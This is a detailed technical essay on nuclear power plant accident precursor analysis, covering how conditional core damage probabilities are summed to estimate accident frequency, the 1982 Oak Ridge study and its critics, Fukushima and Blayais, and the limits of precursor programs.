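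It is harder to say how often the analysis changes what the NRC does. The NRC issued five information notices and one bulletin about four of the seven precursors from fiscal years 2010 to 2012 that had a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. But serious events would have attracted attention anyway, and the bulletin on Byron came out before the program published its results. The calculated probability seems to have mattered most when the NRC had to set priorities among events or defend a demand on licensees, as it did after Wolf Creek.

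The weakest step is applying what is learned from one plant's analysis to the models of other plants. In their report on 1994, Belles and colleagues explain that licensees' comments often identified equipment or procedures missing from the models. The analysts used each comment only in the analysis it concerned, and did not have the resources to check whether it applied elsewhere. The NRC has since built a much better system for tracking corrections, but some problems have persisted. The same report lists the models' treatment of AC power recovery and battery depletion as known weaknesses that were being improved. Three decades later, most SPAR models still gave too much credit for restoring offsite power after the batteries had run out.

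## Adding precursors up to estimate accident frequency

Comparing individual precursors with risk models shows which failures the models leave out. Analysts can also add precursors up to check whether the models' total accident frequency is about right. They sum the conditional core damage probabilities (CCDPs), divide by the reactor-years in which the events happened, and compare the result with the core damage frequency (CDF) that PRAs predict. A large gap suggests that the models are wrong somewhere, even if analysts can't tell where. The first such estimate, in 1982, was far above what PRAs had predicted, and the NRC, its contractors and the industry argued about it for more than a year.

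### The formula

To calculate CDF, a PRA multiplies the frequency of each kind of initiating event, f, by the average probability that it leads to core damage, q, and adds up the products. Over T reactor-years, an event with frequency f should happen about f × T times. If an analyst writes down q each time it happens and divides the total by T, the answer is f × q on average. Doing this for every kind of event gives:

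Estimated CDF = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) / T

Here Pᵢ is the probability of core damage assigned to event i. The minutes of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS, 1983) give this formula and compare it to an approach that Apostolakis and Mosleh described in 1979.

Counting only accidents is the same calculation with a score of 1 for each accident and 0 for everything else, so it ignores most of the evidence. By the end of 1979, American light-water reactors had run for 432 reactor-years and had one severe accident, at Three Mile Island. A frequency based on a single accident could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Near misses add information only if the analyst scores them correctly.

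### Where double counting enters

The formula works if Pᵢ is q, the average for that kind of event. Precursor analysts instead use the CCDP, which holds the observed failures fixed but not the observed successes. This is a sensible way to rank events, but adding up the results counts the same risk more than once.

Suppose a plant suffers core damage after an initiating event only if systems A and B both fail, and each fails 10 percent of the time, independently of the other. These probabilities are unrealistically high to keep the numbers simple. Out of 1,000 initiating events, 10 should end in core damage.

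| What happened | Number of events | CCDP of each | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems worked | 810 | 0.01 | 8.1 |
| Only A failed | 90 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Only B failed | 90 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Both failed | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | – | 36.1 |

The sum is 3.6 times the true value. Precursor programs mostly leave out events in which nothing failed, which lowers the sum to 28, still 2.8 times the true value. In general, each independent system inflates the full sum by a factor of 2 − p, where p is its probability of failure. With n reliable systems, the full sum is nearly 2ⁿ times the true value.

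NRC licensing staff proposed a correction. *Interim Research Information Letter 136 for the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* (Minogue, 1983) described it as splitting each sequence into an observed part and a "complementary part". In the example, an analyst could take the failure of A as the observed part and always calculate the probability that B fails. A failed 100 times, and 100 × 0.1 is 10, the right answer. The analyst must choose the split before looking at the events, because treating whichever system failed as the observed part also counts the 90 failures of B and gives 19.

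The correction can greatly underestimate the number of accidents if the failures are not independent. Suppose that A and B each still fail 100 times, but a shared fault makes them fail together 50 times instead of 10. The true number of accidents is then 50. The simple sum is 68.5, only about 1.4 times the true number, because most of it comes from actual accidents. The corrected method still gives 10, a fifth of the true number, because it uses B's usual probability of failure. An analyst could avoid this by estimating how often B fails when A has already failed, but real safety systems fail so rarely that there may be no such cases to count.

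Degraded conditions cause another kind of double counting. The ΔCDP of a broken pump already accounts for the initiating events expected while it was broken. If the analyst adds it to the CCDPs of the initiating events that did happen, the sum includes too many initiating events. Minogue, who directed the NRC's research office, therefore argued that only precursors with an actual initiating event belong in a frequency estimate.

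### The Oak Ridge estimate

Minarick and Kukielka followed that rule in their study of events from 1969 to 1979. They classed 52 of their 169 precursors as significant because core damage had a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. Plants did not have to report a loss of main feedwater unless something else also went wrong, so Minarick and Kukielka estimated its contribution separately with an event tree.

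They took many of the failure probabilities in their event trees from the precursors themselves. Minarick explained the method to the NRC's commissioners in July 1982, using backup feedwater as an example. The transcript is the NRC's *Discussion of ORNL Report, "Potential Precursors to Severe Core Damage"* (1982). The files contained eight failures of the whole system. A failure counted as 1 if the crew could not have fixed it within 20 to 30 minutes, 0.5 if they could have fixed it at the equipment, and 0.1 if they could easily have fixed it from the control room. The eight failures came to 6.1. Minarick estimated that all the plants together had called on these systems about 5,600 times, mostly in monthly tests:

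6.1 / 5,624 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³ failures per demand

The number of demands was an engineering judgment, because plants reported failures but not successes. Some events were also used twice. When backup feedwater failed at one plant, the failure became a precursor and also raised the failure probability used to score events at other plants.

Minarick and Kukielka estimated the frequency of severe core damage at between 1.7 × 10⁻³ and 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. The higher figure is the simple sum. The lower one roughly allows for double counting, which they thought might have inflated the sum by up to a factor of three if all the failures were independent. That factor is close to the 2.8 in the two-system example. The NRC's licensing staff thought the true factor could be considerably larger, as it would be with three systems.

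Missed precursors would make the estimate too low. When the authors rechecked a random tenth of the files, they found four more precursors and concluded that they had caught about 83 percent of the total. They later found another, at the La Crosse plant in Wisconsin, in which part of the core had been uncovered.

WASH-1400 had put the frequency of core melt at about 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the new estimate was 34 to 90 times higher. However, the new estimate was for severe core damage, which can occur without melting. Duke Power, which ran the Oconee plant, told the NRC that the two measures differed by about a factor of ten. Adjusting for that would still leave the new estimate roughly three to nine times higher.

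### The three events behind most of the total

Three events contributed about 84 percent of the higher estimate. Three Mile Island counted as 1 because the core damage actually happened, so it accounted for about half the total.

The second largest contribution came from the fire at Browns Ferry 1 on 22 March 1975, which burned electrical cables and disabled many of the reactor's cooling systems. Operators opened relief valves to lower the pressure so that low-pressure pumps could supply water. That evening they lost control of the valves for more than three hours, and the pressure rose again. The water always stayed at least four feet above the fuel. Minarick and Kukielka estimated the CCDP at 0.39.

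The third was at Rancho Seco in California on 20 March 1978. A dropped light bulb caused a short circuit that cut power to much of the plant's instrumentation. Backup feedwater failed to reach the steam generators, which dried out, and the reactor later cooled too quickly. The CCDP was 0.25. Minogue wrote that this event was arguably a new class of accident sequence that PRAs had not treated.

The estimate for the whole industry therefore depended largely on one accident and the scores assigned to two other events. Without these three events, the estimated frequency falls to roughly 8 × 10⁻⁴.

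The NRC's licensing staff objected that counting Three Mile Island as 1 biased the result. They wanted to treat the early part of the accident as the precursor and calculate the probability of the rest. The choice of period may add to the bias, since the period ends only nine months after the accident. Stopping the count at the end of 1978 would have given a much lower figure from almost the same plants.

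Still, the accident was evidence against the low estimates. If severe accidents happened at 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the chance of at least one in 432 reactor-years would be about 2 percent. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, roughly the average of the PRAs published by early 1983, it would be about 12 percent. One accident therefore casts doubt on the lower figure but not the higher one. Both figures are well below the Oak Ridge estimate. William Cottrell, who ran the Oak Ridge center that did the study, wrote in its preface that the result could be two or three times too low or as much as 100 times too high.

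### The industry's reassessment

In September 1982 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry had set up after Three Mile Island, published a review concluding that the estimate was about 30 times too high. INPO argued that the event trees left out equipment that could have helped, that some of the failures were irrelevant, and that operators deserved more credit for improvising. Its scores for the three main events were much lower.

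| Event | Oak Ridge | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island 2, 1979 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Browns Ferry 1, 1975 | 0.39 | 0.0036 |
| Rancho Seco, 1978 | 0.25 | 0.00036 |

INPO did not dispute that the core at Three Mile Island was damaged. Its 0.27 comes from spreading the accident over about 1,500 reactor-years of commercial operation in the non-communist world, up to 1982, instead of 432. Using a longer period reasonably reduces the bias from stopping just after an accident. But INPO did not look for other precursors in the added years, so it increased the denominator without checking whether the numerator should also increase.

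For Browns Ferry, the two groups used almost the same event tree but different failure probabilities. Minarick and Kukielka treated high-pressure injection as certain to fail, whereas INPO gave it a 5 percent chance of failing. INPO also assigned lower probabilities to operators failing to lower the pressure (6 percent instead of 25) and to the low-pressure pumps failing (1 percent instead of 10). These differences multiply, making INPO's result more than 100 times lower.

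Basin, Erdmann and colleagues looked at the fire in more detail in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (1983). They worked for Science Applications, as did Minarick and Kukielka, but on a separate team. They pointed out that one small high-pressure pump ran throughout the fire. Operators could have raised its flow to about 225 gallons a minute by opening one valve by hand, and 218 would have been enough to keep the core covered from 40 minutes after shutdown. This supports INPO's view that high-pressure injection was not certain to fail. But the operators never did this, and nobody can know from the event whether they would have thought of it if everything else had failed.

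The NRC replied in Minogue's letter that the factor of 30 did not apply to the frequency. INPO seemed to have left out Three Mile Island and compared the sums of all the other significant scores, including those for degraded conditions, which do not count toward the frequency. Minogue's staff applied the same calculations to INPO's and Oak Ridge's figures and found much smaller differences.

| Core damage frequency per reactor-year | Oak Ridge figures | INPO figures |
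|---|---|---|
| All initiating events | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Without the three main events | About 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Ordinary event trees, pressurized water reactors only | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The gap is a factor of four to seven in each row. Some of it probably arises because INPO left out failures to shut the reactor down and failures of long-term cooling. Even with INPO's figures, the total in the first row is about 15 times WASH-1400's estimate of core melt, though most of that comes from Three Mile Island.

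Other critics found plain mistakes. The owner of La Crosse complained that the analysts had misunderstood its cooling systems, and Oak Ridge agreed that correcting the error would lower one event's probability from 1.8 × 10⁻² to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The NRC's licensing staff noticed that the study had given too low a probability to the 1977 event at Davis-Besse, which closely resembled the later accident at Three Mile Island. Minarick replied that the plant's report had not adequately described how operators cut back emergency injection. A team led by Modarres, reviewing the work for Oak Ridge, found no systematic errors in the arithmetic but questioned any comparison with PRAs until the estimate had uncertainty bounds. By October 1983 Oak Ridge had revised the estimate only slightly, to between 1.3 × 10⁻³ and 3.5 × 10⁻³.

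The advisory committee expected large differences to remain even if both groups used the same detailed event trees, because so much depended on judgment. The Browns Ferry scores support this view.

### Whether repairs make old events irrelevant

The most common objection was that licensees fix what goes wrong, so a frequency based on past failures describes plants as they were before the fixes. Point Beach and Kewaunee, both in Wisconsin, had removed the strainers that had clogged their backup feedwater pumps. Haddam Neck in Connecticut had changed a backup feedwater pump so that it no longer needed AC power. *Board Notification* (Purple, 1982), a notice to the NRC's licensing boards, estimated that required modifications should deal with about 85 percent of the risk in the study. The three main events accounted for almost exactly that share, so the estimate seems to assume that the modifications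 had made such events very unlikely.

The people behind the study largely agreed. Cottrell told the advisory committee that critics were wrong to read the result as a forecast, and that core damage had been more likely in the 1970s than it was by 1983. Basin and colleagues recommended treating the figure as a rough indicator of past performance, useful mainly for comparison with figures for later periods calculated the same way.

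The objection is a sound reason not to use the figure for predictions, but it does not justify ignoring repaired faults completely. Other plants often do not make the same repairs in time. Clogged strainers disabled the pumps at Point Beach in April 1974, and the same thing happened at Kewaunee 19 months later. In February 1980, nearly two years after the Rancho Seco event, Crystal River 3 in Florida lost power to similar instrumentation. NRC staff described this as a near miss of the earlier event, and it was one of eight events from 1980 and 1981 that Oak Ridge's draft follow-up study gave a probability above 1 in 1,000.

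The objection also matters much less when the purpose is to test a model. WASH-1400 described plants with the strainers, relief valves and procedures they had in the early 1970s, so it should be tested against events that happened at those plants before the faults were fixed. If analysts delete every event whose cause has since been repaired, the estimate will fall toward zero however bad the model was, because licensees eventually repair most known causes. New faults, which nobody can list in advance, also replace some of the old ones.

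Minogue found the precursor and PRA results "not inconsistent" after leaving out Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco because he assumed that repairs had worked. But Rancho Seco may have been a new class of accident, and he acknowledged that PRAs did not model well the kind of operator error that occurred at Three Mile Island. Without these events, his comparison tested the models mainly on the events they handle best.

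### Later totals

The draft study of 1980 and 1981 gave a frequency of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, more than 90 percent below the simple sum for the 1970s. Most of the difference arises because the draft study included nothing like the three main events in the earlier total. With those events left out, the fall is closer to a factor of three. Part of this smaller fall came from giving plants credit for cooling the core by injecting water and letting it out through the relief valves, which the first study had barely considered. Minogue called the result a "gross downward trend" and warned against relying on it.

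In the 1990s, the comparison with PRAs reversed, and the models appeared to overestimate the risk. The ASP index, the program's yearly measure of precursor risk per operating reactor, averaged 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ for 1992 to 1996. The average CDF in the licensees' individual plant examinations was 6.2 × 10⁻⁵, nearly four times as high.

That conclusion would be hasty, because a few rare events can dominate the index. With roughly 110 reactors, five years is about 550 reactor-years, so the average implies a total score of only about 9 × 10⁻³. Wolf Creek in 1994 and Catawba in 1996 made up more than half of that total. A single core damage accident would have added 1 and raised the index more than a hundredfold. If the licensees' average was right, the chance of such an accident in those five years was only about 3 percent. Most five-year periods will therefore include none of the worst events, and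 the index will often be lower than the true long-run average. Double counting raises the index, but the two errors may not cancel out.

The index also leaves out events below the precursor threshold, and in those years analysts still screened out conditions that could have led to fires or floods. Such an index is better for noticing a large change in one direction than for judging whether PRAs are accurate to within a factor of four.

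### Why matching totals can hide the wrong sequences

Even if the two totals had agreed exactly, the models could still have contained the wrong sequences, because overestimating one risk can offset the omission of another. Minogue reported a mismatch of this kind for pressurized water reactors. PRAs attributed a large share of the core melt risk to losses of coolant, but in the precursors for 1969 to 1979, excluding the three main events, losses of coolant made up only about 5 percent of the risk and losses of feedwater about 60 percent.

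The Wolf Creek event was missing from the plant's own risk study, yet it made up about a third of the summed probability for 1992 to 1996. The index was still far below the licensees' average, so anyone who looked only at the totals would have found no sign that the models had left anything out.

The two totals are also less independent than they look. The precursor estimate uses real initiating events and real failures, but analysts calculate the remaining steps to core damage with event trees much like those in a PRA. A path missing from both sets of event trees adds nothing to either total. Minogue considered the core damage frequency the least reliable of the program's results because estimates further along an event tree depend more on calculation and less on observation. He ranked testing the PRAs' frequencies last among the program's three aims, behind finding important sequences and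 finding those that PRAs missed.

Comparing the parts of the estimates is more informative than comparing the totals, because it depends far less on event trees and shows modelers where to look. The frequency of losing offsite power was 0.041 a year in the Oak Ridge study and 0.04 in WASH-1400. Small losses of coolant were about ten times as frequent as WASH-1400 had assumed, and backup feedwater failed about 30 times as often. Even INPO's much lower figure for backup feedwater was nearly six times WASH-1400's. According to Basin and colleagues, more than half of the backup feedwater failures had happened at Westinghouse plants whose systems an NRC study had ranked as fairly reliable. Minogue thought that most of the remaining difference between the totals came from failures with a shared cause and from subtle interactions between systems, which the PRAs of the time could not model.

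## What precursor analysis cannot detect

The total risk estimated from precursors can match a PRA's estimate even when both miss the same accident path, because analysts use similar event trees for both. Scores for single events have the same weakness: if the model leaves out the way an event could have developed into an accident, the event gets a low score and may never count as a precursor.

### Circular scoring

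Suppose a cooling-water pipe leaks, one of two pumps stops, and the reactor trips. Core damage could then happen in two ways, but the plant's risk model includes only one of them.

| How core damage could follow | In the model? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The second pump fails (0.001) and so does the backup cooling (0.0005) | Yes | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Water reaches the switchgear for both (0.002) and the crew can't restore power in time (0.1) | No | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

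The analyst calculates a CCDP of 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the lowest precursor threshold, and drops the event. The true figure is about 400 times higher, which would make the leak an important precursor.

This makes the published shares of unmodeled precursors harder to interpret. An event like the leak is counted only if someone notices the missing path and adds it to the calculation. The figures of 15 to 30 percent therefore leave out an unknown number of gaps that nobody noticed.

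Frequency estimates have the same weakness. Wheatley and colleagues used precursors to estimate the core damage frequency of American reactors since 1980 at 6 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, with a range of 4 to 8 × 10⁻⁵. The range accounts for chance variation in the number and severity of precursors, but not for accident paths missing from the risk models. The researchers acknowledge that their estimate assumes the underlying analysis is complete.

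Analysts can supplement a plant's risk model when it leaves something out. The NRC gives them time to develop new methods for unusual conditions, and they use the licensee's fire studies where the model omits fire. For example, if a steam-driven cooling system has failed at a boiling water reactor, they look for likely fires that would also disable the other high-pressure pump or the relief valves the crew would need to lower the pressure.

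This works for fire because somebody has already listed the fires. Nobody has studied water reaching the switchgear in the example, so the analyst would have to think of that possibility, perhaps after looking at a drawing of the room.

A better reply is that circularity affects only the part of the sequence that did not happen. If the water had reached the switchgear, the analyst would have marked the switchgear as failed, and the score would have been about 0.1 even though the model had no path from the leak to the switchgear. Real events can therefore expose a gap that no one had imagined. But with these numbers, it would take about 500 such leaks on average for that to happen. Inspections can find the connection sooner, and 13 of the 16 entries on Reyes's list were conditions that had not started an accident sequence. NASA's precursor process also includes a search for mechanisms missing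 from the model.

### Hazards that defeat several barriers at once

Precursor analysis works best when barriers fail one or two at a time, because partial failures then give warning of complete ones. An extreme natural hazard can disable many barriers at once, and a country's reactors may run for decades without a milder event to give warning. Natural phenomena, mostly hurricanes and high winds, caused only five of the 74 American precursors from 2015 to 2024.

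On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Three of its six reactors were running. They shut down and their diesel generators started, but 51 minutes later a tsunami flooded the buildings and the diesels failed. Units 1 and 2 also lost battery power. All three cores were damaged, and hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded in the reactor buildings of Units 1 and 3 and probably Unit 4.

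*When Model Meets Reality* (Ma, 2013) traced the accident through a SPAR model of a typical American boiling water reactor with the same design as Units 2 and 3. Most SPAR models stop at core damage, but this was one of a few that continue to containment failure and the release of radioactive material.

| What happened at Fukushima Daiichi | How the model represented it |
|---|---|
| The earthquake cut off grid power | As a severe earthquake followed by a loss of offsite power |
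| The tsunami flooded the diesels | As a failure of the diesels after an earthquake, with no tsunami |
| Unit 1 had no water injection for about 14 hours | As a fast blackout ending in core damage |
| Steam-driven pumps cooled Unit 2 for nearly 70 hours and Unit 3 for about 36, then stopped | As a slow blackout ending in core damage |
| Crews struggled to vent the containments | As a failure to vent, without the effect of venting on the release |
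| Hydrogen exploded in the reactor buildings | Not modeled |
| Units 2 and 3 released radioactive material after the first evacuations | As large early releases, the same as Unit 1 |

The last mismatch arose partly because the plant had several reactors. Officials ordered the evacuation because of Unit 1, and people had left within about 18 hours of the earthquake, well before the releases from Units 2 and 3. The reactors also affected one another directly. The explosion at Unit 1 slowed work to restore power and opened a panel in Unit 2's reactor building.

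Ma concluded that the model was robust and could describe a complicated real accident "very reasonably". That seems fair for the path from blackout to core damage, but the result is weaker evidence about the model's coverage, because Ma knew the outcome and could choose the branches to match. Nearly any blackout that damages a core will fit a tree whose branches are failures of power and cooling.

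Ma also did not calculate the probability of this sequence under the model. The tree has the same branch whether the diesels fail because of a faulty part or because they are under seawater, but the probabilities are very different. In the earlier worked example, the chance of losing both diesels was 0.0015. A severe earthquake would raise that, but a wave certain to flood both diesels would raise it to 1, more than 600 times the chance in the example. A model can therefore contain the right sequence but badly underestimate its probability at a site on a low coast.

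The other precursors in the Japanese record would have helped little, because their combined frequency gave no indication that one wave could cause the loss of three reactors. Wheatley and colleagues made a rough estimate of core damage frequency for Japan, Korea and India, which had about 2,800 reactor-years between them. The events of March 2011 at Fukushima Daiichi and its neighbor, Fukushima Daini, contributed 1.2 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. All other events contributed 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, which implies about 0.4 core damage accidents over the whole period. At that rate, the chance of at least one accident was roughly one in three, but the chance of three or more was under 1 percent if reactors fail independently.

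Fukushima Daini is the clearest near miss. The tsunami that caused the accident at Fukushima Daiichi also flooded Daini, but one of Daini's four external power lines survived and the operators prevented core damage. This happened on the same day as the Daiichi accident, so it could not have served as a warning.

### Whether Blayais was a forerunner

Wheatley and colleagues maintain that all major accidents have had forerunners. The best candidate for a forerunner of Fukushima is a flood at the Blayais plant on the Gironde estuary in France. On 27 December 1999, a storm and a rising tide pushed water over the plant's sea walls. All four reactors lost at least one of their two grid supplies, and two of them lost both and ran on diesels for about three hours. At Unit 1, the water disabled one of two pairs of essential cooling pumps. At Units 1 and 2, it also disabled the low-pressure injection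 pumps and the containment sprays.

The resemblance depends on how broadly one defines the event. A storm surge is not a tsunami, and the French safety institute estimated that even without the remaining cooling water, the crew would have had more than ten hours before a meltdown. But the similarities matter more for checking what a risk model covers. In both events, water came over the defenses and disabled redundant equipment at several reactors at once. French safety specialists drew this lesson at the time. Vial, Rebour and colleagues (2002) wrote in *Generic results and conclusions of re-evaluating the flooding protection* that the flood clearly showed safety could degrade at every reactor on a site.

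*Results of the Reassessment of the Protection of French Nuclear Power Plants* (Vial and Rebour, 2007) reports that the Blayais flood called into question the design bases for flood protection. The operator upgraded Blayais and its other sites, and the French regulator, ASNR, dates the end of the full review to 2007. The German government also ordered an evaluation of German plants, but unlike the later Fukushima accident, the flood did not lead to worldwide work on protecting low-lying plants. The ASP program covers only American events, so it would not have analyzed the Blayais flood.

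Even if it had, the score could easily have been too low. A CCDP calculation holds the initiating event fixed, including the height of the water, and varies only what the equipment and crew do next. For Unit 1, an analyst would mark one pair of cooling pumps as failed and raise the failure probability of the other pair. This leaves out the more important question of how much higher the water would have had to rise to reach both pairs. The flood peaked at 5.0 to 5.3 meters above the French reference level, and the walls were 5.2 meters high at the front and 4.75 at the sides. With margins this small, a slightly worse storm might have done far more damage. To account for that possibility, the analyst needs an estimate of how often floods reach each height, which precursor reports don't supply.

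A hazard with no precursor at any reactor may have many in historical or geological records. People had recorded more than 200 floods along the Gironde since the year 585, and an official report in 1982 warned against underestimating the combined effect of tide and storm. A safety review in 1998 had already called for higher walls at Blayais, but the operator had postponed the work to 2002. Hazards are therefore worth studying separately from precursors, although this helps only with hazards that somebody has thought to look up.

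### Estimating the chance of something new

If precursors cannot reveal what nobody has seen, they might at least indicate how much remains unseen. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) describes the general problem. After drawing n individuals from a population of unknown types, how likely is it that the next one will be a new type? The most popular answer is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953:

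Chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ N₁ / n

Here N₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once, and n is the number of events. If we compare each event with all the others, exactly N₁ of the n events are the only one of their type, and each of these would have been new had it come last. If the next event is like the previous ones, its chance of being new is therefore about N₁/n.

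Suppose analysts sort 100 precursors into 40 types, and 12 of the types have appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next precursor is of a new type is 12/100, or 12 percent. The chance that at least one of the next ten is of a new type is then 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72 percent. These counts are illustrative, as the NRC does not publish such a classification.

The estimate depends heavily on how analysts define a type. If they split five of the types that have two events each, they have ten more types with a single event, and the estimate rises to 22 percent. Such decisions are not obvious, as the concrete sealant at LaSalle showed.

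Small samples also make the estimate unstable. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which 15 answers from a language model fall into six groups, three of them with one answer each. The estimated probability of an unseen answer is 3/15, or 20 percent, close to the 21 percent assigned in the example. But one more or one fewer single-answer group would have moved the estimate by almost seven percentage points. The paper's correction pulls the estimate toward 50 percent when rare types dominate the sample. In 360 experiments, it improved stability most where samples were small and dominated by types that had appeared once. For reactors, a shift toward 50 percent would mostly reflect how little information the data contain.

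The formula also assumes that events are independent and come from a fixed population, but neither is true of reactors. When one plant finds a fault, others look for it, as they did with the cracked nozzles around 2001. A type of event that had been seen once is then seen many times, and the estimate falls even though nobody has learned anything about other types. *Just Wing It* (2024) shows that this kind of clustering can cause an error that more data does not remove. If a sequence mostly repeats its previous type, the Good–Turing estimate stays low even when most types have never appeared.

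Changes to plants limit what the estimate can show. If licensees fixed each fault at every plant after it first appeared, each type of precursor would appear only once, and the estimated chance that the next one would be a new type would be 100 percent. That would be correct, but it would not show whether to expect the next precursor in a month or in 20 years. New equipment can also introduce failures that could not have occurred in earlier events.

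Selective reporting probably makes the estimate too low. The program's screening tends to drop events that don't fit any of its lists, and those events are the most likely to be the only one of their type. If screening had removed eight such events from the example, the full record would have 20 single-event types among 108 events, or 19 percent instead of 12 percent.

Very rare types pose a more fundamental limit. If events are independent, the estimated chance of an unseen type gets closer to the true chance as data accumulate, but it can still be wrong by a large factor. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator can avoid this without some assumption about how common the different types are. The formula also does not account for how dangerous the unseen types are. An estimate of zero when the true chance is 1 in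 1,000 is a tiny error for a botanist counting plants, but for a reactor those missed types could make up the whole risk.

The Good–Turing estimate is still useful for checking claims that risk models are complete. The NRC's precursor data are public, so someone could sort the events into types in two or three ways and report the estimate for each. If every reasonable classification put the chance that the next precursor would be of a new type above 10 percent, it would be hard to argue that studying events could no longer improve the models.

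### What 74 precursors can establish

The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total in the program's history. Two of them, both losses of offsite power, accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. On average, each contributed about 67 times as much risk as one of the others.

There were about 14 precursors a year in fiscal years 1993 to 2004 and about seven a year in the recent decade. This drop is too large to be chance, and the number of reactors fell by much less. Analysts also began including earthquakes in 2018 and high winds in 2020 when scoring degraded conditions, which should have raised the count. Licensees now file fewer event reports, and it is hard to tell how much of that comes from fewer failures and how much from changes in what they must report. But ordinary failures at American plants have very likely become less common.

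The risk total is much less certain than the number of precursors, because the two largest events account for about two-thirds of it. One more event of that size would have raised the total by about a third. If such events occur at random, two in ten years is consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from one every 40 years to seven every ten years. The equivalent range for all 74 precursors is about 58 to 93 every ten years, so the decade's data give a far better estimate of how often minor precursors occur than of how often serious ones do.

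The NRC found no significant trend in precursors with a probability of at least 10⁻⁴, but there were only two. Even if both had happened in the second half of the decade, chance alone would produce that pattern one time in four. The analysis would probably have missed a doubling of the rate. The agency tested nine groups of precursors and found one significant trend, a decrease at boiling water reactors. That is also weak evidence, because nine independent tests would produce at least one significant trend by chance about 37 percent of the time.

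A trend test can also miss a real change. Diesel generator failures led to 16 precursors in the last three years of the period, matching the program's three-year record, set from 1990 to 1992, when there were more reactors. The NRC tested the full decade and found no significant trend. The agency reported the increase separately, which was sensible because waiting for significance could take years.

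The NRC concludes from the absence of increasing trends that licensees' risk management is keeping the industry's risk flat or decreasing. The data are consistent with this, but they would look much the same if the risk from rare, severe events had risen somewhat. The agency also states that no new component failure modes appeared. Even with a thorough check of every precursor, finding none in 74 would be compatible with up to about 4 percent of precursors involving a new failure mode. At the recent rate of precursors, that would be as many as one every three or four years.

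Fewer precursors also mean fewer chances to find gaps in the models. If 20 percent of precursors are unmodeled, plants produced almost three such events a year from 1993 to 2004 and produce about one and a half a year today. As plants become safer, evidence about the models' coverage accumulates more slowly, so the NRC has more reason to look at low-scoring and rejected events than it had 20 years ago.

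## Precursor programs in other countries and industries

Regulators in several other countries also analyze precursors, and NASA has adapted the NRC's approach for spacecraft. All of them sometimes encounter events that their risk models cannot represent. Analysts can then set the event aside, extend the model, or reason directly from the event about what else might have happened.

Sattison counts 149 events from 1990 to 1992 that American analysts set aside, compared with 84 precursors. The yearly number set aside had already fallen from 51 to 19 before plant-specific models came into use, and by 1997 it was zero.

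### Reactor programs outside the United States

In 2001 the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body within the OECD, held a workshop on precursor analysis in Brussels. Wheatley and colleagues report that some participants had needed to improve or extend a risk model before it could represent a particular event correctly. They write "several participants" in one passage and "many" in another, so there is no percentage to compare with the American figures. Their account still suggests that such gaps were not limited to the NRC's models.

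The workshop could not prescribe a best level of detail for the models either. The PRA for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has more than 200 initiating events, 21,730 basic events and over 10,000 pages of documentation. It includes entries for a solar storm and for a plugged service water intake, which is roughly what ice caused at Wolf Creek in 1996. A model that size can cover many unusual events, but Wheatley and colleagues, one of whom works at Leibstadt, say that only highly specialized experts can try to understand such models fully. Their size also makes them slow to change.

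They propose the opposite approach, with a few simple models that each represent a common reactor design as a set of blocks such as "reactor shutdown" and "decay heat removal". Analysts would use them to roughly score more than 100 events. The first versions would leave out internal fires, floods and external hazards, so they would not cover the fire risk at Kewaunee or the earthquake flood at Oconee.

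Simple models are also less useful for checking coverage, because almost any event fits a model made of large blocks. The analyst can mark a block as failed whatever the cause. The compressed-air flaw at Point Beach would be recorded as a failure of backup feedwater, and the model would not show that losing compressed air could also disable the relief valves. The share of unmodeled events would fall, but only because the model was too general for an event to contradict it.

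The French and German safety institutes, IRSN and GRS, have also analyzed precursors. In South Korea, Jang, Park and Jae published a precursor method in 2017 and applied it to significant precursors. Most national programs rely largely on models of individual plants, but the programs' methods, aims and published figures vary too much for easy comparison. When Wheatley and colleagues compared regions, they had to convert severity ratings into very rough probabilities for every country except the United States.

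Spain's nuclear regulator, the CSN, is building a standard risk model with the Technical University of Madrid. Meléndez, Sánchez-Perea and colleagues explain in *Standardized Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* (2022) that reviewing the licensees' models is not enough, because a reviewer can hardly keep track of all the assumptions behind them. Precursor analysis is one of the new model's five purposes. The team compared the Spanish plants' models with one another and with the NRC's, and CSN experts settled the important differences. The first version describes a generic Westinghouse plant with three cooling loops and has 1,381 basic events, about a sixteenth as many as Leibstadt's model. It leaves out undetected human errors that disable equipment before an accident begins, so an analyst would have to extend it to represent the wrongly calibrated gauges at Oconee.

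Meléndez and colleagues tried the model on a loss of offsite power at a two-reactor site, taken from the NRC's precursor program. At Unit 1, the steam-driven backup feedwater pump was being tested when the reactor tripped. Operators stopped the test, restarted the pump and sent its water to a steam generator. The model could represent a pump being out for testing, but apparently not a crew cutting the test short. The team added one basic event for the test, with a probability of 1, and another for the crew failing to restart the pump before the steam generators boiled dry. They set the second probability at 0.02 because the crew had 40 minutes for a 20-minute job. The CCDP was 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, close to the 2 × 10⁻⁴ in public documents about the event.

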